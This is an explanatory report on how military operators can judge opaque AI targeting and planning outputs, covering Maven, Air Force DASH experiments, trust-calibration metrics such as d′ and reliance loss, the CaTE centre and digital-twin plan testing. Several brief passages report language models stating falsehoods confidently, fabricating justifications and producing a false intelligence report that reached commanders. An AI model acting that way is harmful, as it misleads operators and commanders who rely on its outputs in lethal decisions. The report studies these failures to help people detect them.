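# Tools for Helping Military Operators Calibrate Trust in Opaque AI Outputs

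## Why military AI outputs are hard to judge, and what trust means here

Military decision-support systems are programs that assess a situation or recommend an action and leave a person to accept or reject the result. Armed forces use them to find targets in imagery, match weapons to targets and draft plans. Many of the newer systems use machine learning and are opaque "black boxes", meaning that the operator cannot follow how the system got from the input to its answer. The operator may be an analyst, a pilot, a member of a drone crew, a staff officer or a commander. Researchers and defence companies have proposed many aids to help operators judge such outputs. An aid can make operators more willing to accept the software's outputs without making them any better at spotting the wrong ones, and much of the research tries to distinguish these two effects.

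### A label, a ranking and a plan

The simplest output is a label on an image. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, computer-vision models search satellite and drone video, and the screen shows a yellow box around each object they classify as a potential target (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). The operator cannot see what in the picture produced the label or which images the model was trained on, and so cannot tell whether the scene resembles the training images. But the operator can still check the label before anyone acts, because whether a tank is there is a question of fact. Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, notes that an operator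 can go back to the sensor data and look, but calls this straightforward in concept and difficult in practice. The vehicle may be under a net at dusk, for example, and the operator may have dozens of other boxes to check.

A ranked list of recommendations is harder to check. Once an operator selects a detected target, Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets able to strike it, and the operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Each of those figures has a correct value, but the order of the list depends on how the algorithm weighs time against fuel and which considerations its designers included. In DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment on matching weapons to targets, software produced ten options in about eight seconds while human crews needed 16 minutes for three, but some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI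 Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon assigned to a target in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Claude described the errors as subtle rather than blatant. Every figure beside such an option could be accurate, so an operator could check them all and still miss the error. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that these tools also structure a decision before the human enters it. An operator can reject every option on the list without considering one that was left out.

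The hardest output to judge is the course of action, a candidate plan that a staff compares with others before the commander chooses. Language models can now draft these. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes a research system, COA-GPT, that takes mission information as text or images and returns plans within seconds. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders at similar speed. The operator reads a fluent plan, perhaps with reasons attached, but cannot see why the model produced that plan rather than another, or whether the attached reasons influenced it. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can state falsehoods confidently and fabricate justifications.

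Nobody can establish in advance that such a plan will work. Pfaff adds that even the outcome may show little about whether the plan was good, since a plan that failed may have been the best one available and a plan that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find. With a mystery, such as an enemy's intent, it may be impossible to tell that one has found the solution. The vehicle label is a puzzle, while a course of action is a mystery that includes some puzzles. A staff officer can check that the tanker aircraft carries enough fuel, but not that the enemy will do what the plan assumes.

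Evaluators can rate a plan without carrying it out. In DASH-3, later in 2025, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best AI tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent for military planners, who took about 19 minutes. However, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) noted that the organisers chose a scenario outside the participants' normal training, that the company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the briefing data for it, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, acknowledges that the simulation also did not fully model weather, the factor behind Claude's example from DASH-2. The 97 per cent rating also does not show whether an operator given those plans would have picked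 out the bad 3 per cent.

### Maven Smart System in the targeting process

Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, brings labels, rankings and draft plans onto one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and initially used to apply machine learning to drone footage. Maven has tools for each stage of the US Army's targeting cycle: deciding what to strike, detecting it, delivering the strike and assessing the result. Detections appear on a shared map alongside other intelligence, which came from 179 sources at US Central Command in 2024. Analysts review and validate the labels. An algorithm ranks the assets, the operator orders the strike, and the same interface shows video of the effects. Palantir says in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Far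 fewer people do this work than before. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the Iraq War.

Use of Maven has spread quickly. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). War with Iran began between those dates, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Some 5,500 Marines had used the system in a single month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes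 Maven available service-wide*). NATO allies use it too. Other armed forces have their own systems, including Gospel and Lavender in Israel and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva in Ukraine (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of misjudging a system

In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) define trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, add that trust requires risk. A person who could verify every output without effort would not need to trust the system. Together, these accounts describe trust as an attitude, an operator's expectation that the system will serve the operator's goal under uncertainty.

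Some scholars object to applying the word "trust" to software, because trust between people includes a belief in the other's goodwill and software has no will. Balis and O'Neill answer that positive expectations about a system's behaviour are enough, whatever one thinks about its intentions. An operator loses little by leaving goodwill out, since the remaining expectation is about performance and can be checked against how the system performs.

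Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it merits that expectation for a given task in given conditions. A classifier might deserve trust for tanks in open desert but not for the same tanks in a snow-covered town. Konaev and colleagues observe that defence research has concentrated on the system, hoping to build trust into it through features such as transparency and robustness. They cite a Center for Naval Analyses report for the opposing view that trust is not a trait of the system. Engineers can make a classifier more accurate without the analyst who uses it knowing how accurate it is.

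Reliance is whether the operator follows the output. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by watching what they do, and the results can differ. An operator may follow a recommendation they doubt because time has run out, or check one they believe because the rules require it.

Operators can rely on automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, and Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong guidance, as when an analyst approves a box that labels a farm truck a missile launcher. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert came, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher under a net because the system drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn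 and colleagues count the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example, on the reading that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

Both definitions refer to accuracy, so a high acceptance rate proves nothing by itself. It is sensible to follow a system that is nearly always right. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability and rises and falls with it from case to case. In practice, calibrated trust shows up as discrimination, the ability to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. An operator who accepts nine in ten of a system's correct identifications and nine in ten of its wrong ones relies on it heavily but does not discriminate at all. An aid that only makes operators more willing to accept outputs will reduce algorithm aversion but increase automation bias.

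Reports from the field often don't distinguish between these results. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told the Air Force's writer that the tools were user-friendly and saved time, and that outputs amounting to "about 80% solutions" had increased the lieutenant's trust. This is evidence that one operator liked the tools and came to trust them more. A commander would want to know whether the participants could reliably find the missing 20 per cent, but Henley gives no figure for that.

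### What makes the military case harder

Office workers and doctors also receive opaque outputs, and much of what psychologists know about trust in automation comes from civilian settings. Several conditions of military work make these outputs harder to judge, most plainly the lack of time. The 18th Airborne Corps's ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people divided the decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision to open the sensor data, examine it, and consider the weather. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans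 can authenticate, critics warn*).

Combat data are scarce, and conditions shift away from those the data describe. One example from 2021 is an experimental Air Force target recogniser trained to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at an oblique angle. It did this well, but the Air Force then asked it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that it was right about 25 per cent of the time on this second task, while its confidence was 90 per cent. Its success on the first task would have given an operator good but misleading grounds for trusting it on the second. The software can also change. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools until a contract dispute in early 2026 led the Pentagon to order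 its vendors to remove the model from their military products. What operators had learned about where Claude's drafts tended to go wrong may not apply to a replacement.

Military analysts, unlike radiologists, face an opponent who studies their tools. CSET lists deception among the things that skew commanders' data on opposing forces. Machine-learning systems can also be fooled by altered inputs. Konaev and colleagues recall an image of a turtle that an algorithm classified as a gun after researchers changed pixels in ways no human eye could see. The image still looks like a turtle to a person, so anyone who checked it would catch this particular trick.

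Operators learn how far to trust a system by finding out when it was wrong, and in war they often do not find out. A biopsy may show whether a radiologist read a doubtful shadow correctly. By contrast, video of a strike shows the damage but may not show whether the system correctly identified what was in the building. An analyst who rejects a correct identification may never learn of the mistake. High accuracy also gives operators less practice in catching errors, because they see fewer of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

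Finally, the person who judges the output is seldom the only one who acts on it. Balis and O'Neill argue that trust has to exist among operators, commanders, political leaders and the public, and these people see different things. The analyst sees the box on the video, while the commander may see a target folder that reduces the analyst's doubts to a line of text or leaves them out. Language models make this problem worse because their errors read like finished staff work. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* recounts how, in the spring of 2026, a chatbot's false account of a Chinese ship's cargo travelled up the US chain of command as a standard intelligence report. A junior operator may also hesitate to contradict a system that the commander has publicly praised.

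### The families of explanation aid

An explanation aid is anything added to an output to help a person judge it. Simulations and digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep updated with data from the real system or environment, let an operator try out a recommended action before anyone carries it out. Adversarially trained networks can supply contrasting examples that show what would have changed an answer, and can expose inputs on which a classifier fails. Confidence displays use a number or signal to give an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. Feature attributions mark the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most. Written reasons justify the output in ordinary language, but may not match what drove it.

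## How to tell calibrated trust from habitual acceptance

An analyst who approves nearly every box that Maven draws may be judging each one well or may have stopped looking, and a supervisor cannot tell which by counting approvals. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to the 1980s, when researchers found people following computer advice even where it was clearly wrong. The review also found that the field still had no single definition of appropriate trust, but the competing definitions overlap and suggest several tests that can distinguish calibrated trust from habitual acceptance.

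### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, described three ways in which trust can match a system's capabilities. Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to those capabilities. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to its performance at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

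Suppose a classifier labels vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time in open desert and 55 per cent of the time in towns, and half its images come from each. Its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. An analyst who expects 75 per cent accuracy in both settings is right about the average but has no resolution, and will accept too many labels in towns without checking them and spend too long checking labels in the desert. A colleague who expects 80 per cent in the desert and 70 per cent in towns has noticed the difference but puts it at 10 points instead of 40, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

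Specificity matters most when a platform does several jobs. Good experience with Maven's vehicle labels is no reason to trust its ranking of strike aircraft, let alone a language model's draft plan, but an analyst with low functional specificity will trust those too. Such an analyst would have trusted the Air Force's experimental target recogniser on a task it failed because it had succeeded at a similar one. Temporal specificity covers changes such as nightfall, a new camouflage net or last night's software update.

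Lee and See also sorted the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how its algorithms work), and purpose (why its designers built it). Most explanation aids describe process. The desert analyst, however, lacks a record of performance by terrain, and an explanation of the algorithm would not necessarily make up for that.

### Trust that would fall if the system got worse

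Trust can also match a system's reliability by luck. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. In their example, a project with a large budget tends to produce both a good model and a polished interface, so a user who trusts the model because of the interface will often be right. But that trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Military operators could easily end up with such trust. When the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from their military products, they had to replace the model but had no reason to change the interface.

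Jacovi and Miller propose a test in which researchers measure users' trust, change the system's actual performance, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. An armed force could run this test by giving analysts a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time and, after a week, swapping it for one that is right 70 per cent of the time without changing the display. If analysts' trust stayed the same, it would have been based on something other than the classifier's accuracy.

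A fall in trust would be encouraging but incomplete evidence. It would show that the analysts had noticed a general decline, but not that they could tell which labels were wrong. Jacovi and Miller make that ability central to what it means to trust that a model is correct. They imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern, such as a credit-scoring model that does better for some groups of applicants than for others. A user who learns the pattern can sensibly rely on the model in some cases and ignore it in the rest, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

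Jacovi and Miller, like Balis and O'Neill, hold that trust requires risk. They argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

An operator's acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of calibrated trust. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no answers, 80 of them right, and rejecting an answer means choosing the other one. Adams accepts all 100 answers and makes 80 correct decisions. Baker accepts 80 at random. On average, Baker accepts 64 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions. Clark also accepts 80, but chooses them with some skill. Clark accepts 72 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, making 84 correct decisions.

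| Operator | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 | no value |
| Baker | 80 | 64 | 16 | 68 | 0 |
| Clark | 80 | 72 | 8 | 84 | about 1.5 |

Baker and Clark have the same acceptance rate, and only Clark can tell a good answer from a bad one. The measure in the last column, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen. It compares the share of right answers that an operator accepts, H, with the share of wrong answers accepted, F:

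d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Baker accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so the two terms cancel and d′ is 0. Clark accepts 90 per cent of the right answers (z = 1.28) and 40 per cent of the wrong ones (z = −0.25), so d′ is about 1.5. Adams accepts everything. The formula has no finite value for a rate of 100 per cent, but Adams has shown no sign of being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

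Accuracy also misleads, though less obviously. Adams is no better than Baker at telling right answers from wrong ones but makes 12 more correct decisions, because following a system that is right 80 per cent of the time beats ignoring it at random. An aid that made operators like Baker behave like Adams would raise both acceptance and accuracy, and its makers could present it as a success. An aid might also make Clark readier to accept all answers, whether right or wrong. If Clark then accepted 77 right answers and 12 wrong ones, Clark's correct decisions would rise from 84 to 85 and d′ would stay at about 1.5, but the number of wrong answers approved would rise by half. If each answer were a target identification, a commander might well prefer Clark's earlier performance, despite its lower accuracy.

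In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

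Many researchers still report measures that cannot distinguish calibrated trust from habitual acceptance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments meant to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement and switching rates do not account for whether the advice was right.

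### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

Even a good d′ leaves something open. Clark may have accepted many of those 72 right answers because they matched what Clark already thought, in which case the system contributed nothing to them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer before they see the advice and then answer again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the system agreed at the outset, because nobody can tell from these who relied on whom. From the disagreements they calculate two ratios:

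- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who could always tell the system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones would score 100 per cent on both ratios. Someone who always deferred to the system would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never changed their mind would score the reverse. An aid that only makes people more deferential raises the first ratio and lowers the second.

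A high score on one ratio means little without the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants who received advice without explanations switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.6 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as to right advice. This looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 71.9 per cent.

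The method suits some military tasks better than others. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and the vehicle together, so there is no first answer to record. Having analysts label each image before they see the box would provide one, but it would also use up the time the software is meant to save and might make them think harder than they do at work. The method also sets aside cases where the analyst and the classifier agree, which excludes one of the more dangerous military cases, in which a decoy fools both.

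Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person could recognise, from random errors, which do not. If every error were random, nobody could tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the best policy would be to accept everything from a system that did better than its user on average. Adams would then be behaving ideally, but no measure could distinguish Adams from someone who had stopped paying attention.

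### Separating over-reliance from poor discrimination

To judge Adams fairly, then, we need to know how well anybody could have done with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on that comparison. Its benchmark is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the system's answer, and chooses between the two answers to maximize that score. The lower baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two, person or system, does better on average. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that case-by-case judgement could add.

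An operator can fall short of the benchmark in two ways. The operator may accept too many or too few of the system's answers, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or accept a sensible number but pick the wrong ones, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two, they calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could achieve while accepting exactly as many of the system's answers as the operator did. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and discrimination loss is this score minus the operator's actual score.

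Suppose that, in the 100-answer example, the operators had initially favoured the opposite answer in every case. Suppose also that a careful look at the evidence would have sorted the cases into 70 clear ones, of which the system got 68 right, and 30 doubtful ones, of which it got 12 right. Always following the system gives the baseline of 80 correct decisions. The rational decision-maker accepts the 70 clear answers and rejects the 30 doubtful ones, which gives 68 plus 18, or 86 correct decisions. Judgement can therefore add at most 6 correct decisions to the baseline.

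Clark, with 84, falls 2 short. That is also the best possible score for anyone who accepts 80 answers (the 70 clear ones and any 10 of the doubtful ones), so Clark discriminates as well as the evidence allows but accepts ten answers too many. Baker falls 18 short, 2 from accepting too many answers and 16 from accepting the wrong ones. Adams falls 6 short, all of it reliance loss, because Adams accepts every answer and so makes no choice between cases that could be assessed. Accepting everything therefore counts as over-reliance under this framework, even though the remedy may be to teach the operator to discriminate.

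Separating how much advice people accept from which advice they accept can change what researchers conclude. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice had not improved results, and the original team suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants had accepted too much advice, but calculated that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should help users recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to raise or lower trust overall. In another experiment they reanalysed, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker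 gained almost nothing from consulting both the AI and the participants.

The framework uses payoffs, so a military tester could penalize approving a farm truck as a missile launcher more heavily than rejecting a real launcher. But it requires the correct answer to every case, so it cannot be used for most courses of action. It also requires the operator's own first answer. When every image or text is different, the benchmark is an estimate. Guo and colleagues' main results use an upper bound, which in effect assumes the rational decision-maker already knows which answers in the data were right, though they report that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

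### Behavioural signs of habit

Outside an experiment, supervisors seldom know which outputs are correct, so they have to infer habitual acceptance from what operators do. The most direct way is to insert seeded errors, outputs that testers know to be wrong, among the ordinary ones and count how many the operator catches. An operator who misses one may still have been judging the outputs, because the error may have been impossible to see. Testers can check this by giving the same material to other operators without the system's label. Suppose the system's label for a farm truck is "missile launcher". If most operators identify the truck correctly without the label, but most of those who see the label approve it, the label caused the misses.

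A test that seeds errors into AI outputs also needs to count the correct outputs that the operator rejects, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Crews who notice a tank labelled as a ship might still miss subtler mistakes like those in DASH-2.

A harder problem is that errors can be rare. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, testers need roughly 100 errors to estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points. Only 3 per cent of plans from the best tool in DASH-3 were non-viable, so testers would need more than 3,000 plans to see that many errors. To avoid this, researchers usually make errors more common in their tests. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86 per cent accurate, for instance, but they chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. People have more reason to stay alert when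 half of the cases contain errors than when one in thirty does, so such tests probably overstate the share of errors that operators would catch in normal use. Testers also cannot create realistic conditions by putting false targets into a live feed, because someone might strike one.

A sign that is easier to collect, from software logs, is whether the operator opened the sensor data before approving an output. Failing to check may be reasonable when the system is nearly always right and checking is slow, but it is stronger evidence of habitual acceptance when the operator had time. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, make this point about the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and who, they say, had both the time and the ability to examine the tracks first. A log of checks shows only that the operator had a chance to tell good outputs from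 bad ones, since an operator may glance at the data and approve the output regardless. It also matters what the operator opened, because reading the system's reasons does not necessarily mean checking its output. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) who used the underlying evidence tended to say that they relied on the AI less, whereas those who used its explanations tended to say that they relied on it more.

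A log can also record how long each decision takes. Someone who judges each output should usually take longer over a half-hidden vehicle than over one in the open, so approving both in the same two seconds suggests habit. But a deadline can make a careful operator spend the same time on both, and an expert may recognise both immediately. Slower decisions on hard cases show that the operator noticed the difficulty, but the operator may still have judged wrongly. Quick approval may also reflect agreement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less once they agreed with its conclusion. An operator who does this may miss faulty reasoning, but has still formed a view of the conclusion, unlike one who approves out of habit.

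The timing and checking records are much more informative when the system's reliability changes. If an operator checks more often and approves more slowly in conditions where the system does badly, they are responding to a real difference in reliability. Someone who behaves the same way in desert and town, and before and after an update, even though the system's reliability differs, is probably acting from habit.

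### Trust questionnaires

Asking operators how much they trust a system is easier than any of this. Questionnaires typically have people rate their agreement with statements. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, and more than 100 definitions of trust in technology. One measure, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), matters in defence testing. Its developers published an initial validation in 2020 and a further study in 2022 on predicting trust in automated systems.

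A trust questionnaire can be internally consistent and still predict behaviour poorly. Participants' answers to Schemmer and colleagues' four statements agreed closely with one another, so the statements seemed to measure a single attitude. But people who saw explanations switched to correct advice noticeably more often than those who didn't, while average trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance predicted how often they followed the AI's advice, but accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

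A high score on a scale of complacency towards automation does not necessarily mean that an operator is careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say the idea needs more research. A commander who used such a scale to screen out careless operators might remove the wrong people.

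Testers usually give the questionnaire once, at the end of a trial, which makes it nearly useless for judging resolution because a single score cannot show whether trust varies from case to case. They could learn more by asking for a rating with each output, or by repeating the questionnaire after changing the system's accuracy, as Jacovi and Miller's test requires. Razin and Alexander likewise argue that testers must keep assessing trust and trustworthiness after the first evaluation. They also warn that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, so a vendor's report of rising scores deserves some suspicion.

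### The Pentagon's attempt to measure calibrated trust

In 2023 the US Defense Department and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* described it as a pilot to help the armed forces evaluate AI systems as use of those systems accelerated. CaTE was to develop standards and methods for showing that a system is trustworthy, and measures of whether people's trust in it is calibrated.

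CaTE has made more visible progress on making AI systems trustworthy than on helping people judge how far to trust them. Its April 2025 guidebook gives recommendations for developing, testing and validating lethal autonomous weapons that include machine learning, according to the research notes *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The guidebook recommends that developers and testers design for and evaluate trustworthiness, calibrated trust and ethics, and it collects emerging practices, metrics and tools for doing so. Companion guides cover the design of human-machine teams and what to consider when testing AI with its users. A later publication, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), advises development teams on preparing data. Better data may make a classifier more trustworthy, but analysts still have to work out how much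 to trust it.

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop wargame and a virtual battlefield to force-on-force exercises and live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They judged existing questionnaires, including TOAST, too general for weapons in battle, and noted that the data behind such scales came mainly from civilians or from young service members with little experience of soldiering. In their own version, soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding casualties on their own side.

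The first results were discouraging. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together, on responses from three of the events. The answers fell into four groups. Three made some sense. They covered whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of answers to positively worded questions about trust, which ran opposite to what the team expected. The team concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust" and partly blamed confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once.

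Their other data may prove more useful. In the virtual battlefield, they measured how much soldiers relied on the equipment as well as what the soldiers said about it. At the live firing, they assigned soldiers to three groups that used a drone with different levels of success, which comes close to the change in real trustworthiness that Jacovi and Miller call for. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. When they published in 2025, they were still analysing the recordings and looked to future funding to finish the work. As of late 2026, CaTE appears to have issued guidance for people who build and test AI, but no validated measure of whether a soldier accepts the right outputs.

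## Simulations and digital twins that let operators test a recommendation

Military staffs already test plans by hand in wargames, in which some officers play the enemy and respond to the plan move by move. A computer simulation can test a plan that software recommended in the same way, and can repeat the test thousands of times. A digital twin runs the simulation on current data from the real place, force or machine.

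Usage of the term "digital twin" varies. Giberna, Voos and colleagues (2025), in *On Digital Twins in Defence*, reserve it for models that exchange data with the real equipment automatically in both directions, so that the model can also send control signals. They call a model that only receives data automatically a "digital shadow", and one that people update by hand a "digital model". By that standard, a planning tool that reads unit positions from a live map and shows a forecast to a staff officer is a digital shadow. This does not make it less useful to the officer, who does not want the forecast to control the units.

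### Testing a plan step by step

Suppose planning software recommends sending a tank company across a river by the northern road to reach a town before dawn. The operator first loads the current situation into the twin: the terrain, the weather, the positions and fuel of friendly units, and the best available estimate of the enemy. This can be the slowest step. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture* (Pfaff and Hickey, 2025) lists differences in data format and classification level among the obstacles to using AI in planning.

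The operator then runs the plan many times. Nobody knows exactly how fast the column will move, how many tanks will break down or when the enemy will notice them, so the twin draws a new value for each from a plausible range in every run. If the tanks reach the town in time in 720 of 1,000 runs, the success rate is 72 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The operator should also look at the spread of outcomes, because a plan that fails by arriving an hour late is safer than one that fails just as often by stranding the company on the far bank.

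Next, the operator changes one assumption and runs the plan again. Heavy rain might lower the success rate only from 72 to 68 per cent. But the first 1,000 runs all assumed that the bridge on the northern road was standing, and with the bridge out the plan succeeds in only 31 per cent of runs. The operator now knows that the plan depends on the bridge, which was not clear from the recommendation or the original success rate.

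Whether the staff should still take the recommended northern route depends on the alternatives. If a longer southern route avoids the bridge and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the northern route is better only if the chance of losing the bridge is below about 29 per cent. The staff can send a drone to look at the bridge, or move bridging equipment to the front of the column.

These tests check the recommendation but do not reveal the model's reasoning. The software may have recommended the northern road because it calculated that the bridge would hold, or because northern roads happened to do well in its training data. The simulation would return 72 and 31 per cent in either case. To learn about the model's reasoning, the operator would have to change the input to show that the bridge was out and see whether the model still recommended the northern road.

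In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) argues more broadly for aids of this kind. Koon criticises systems that "recommend and defend" by giving an answer and then justifying it, and prefers tools that let people try out the factors they are worried about. Experts may want to play with a tool simply to find out where it stops working. Koon also expects people who direct the exploration themselves to regret their decisions less and be more satisfied with them. That would be a reason for operators to like a twin, but it would not show that they reject more bad plans. People can test only the assumptions they think of, so an operator who tests a plan against rain, fog and breakdowns but overlooks its assumptions about the bridge might become more confident in a fragile plan.

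### What armed forces and laboratories have built

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype of the same name from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point that applies simulation to a squad of about ten soldiers. The prototype connects the Tactical Assault Kit, mapping software that US forces already use widely, to a combat simulator called RIDE. A squad leader draws a route on the map, and RIDE simulates the squad's advance on an enemy squad through a three-dimensional copy of a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. The leader can then estimate how long the move will take and at what range the shooting will start.

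So far the prototype can load a situation and simulate a plan. Showing the spread of outcomes is harder because, according to Corbett, the Army's command systems have no effective way to display uncertainty. The first version also leaves out weather, although RIDE can simulate it.

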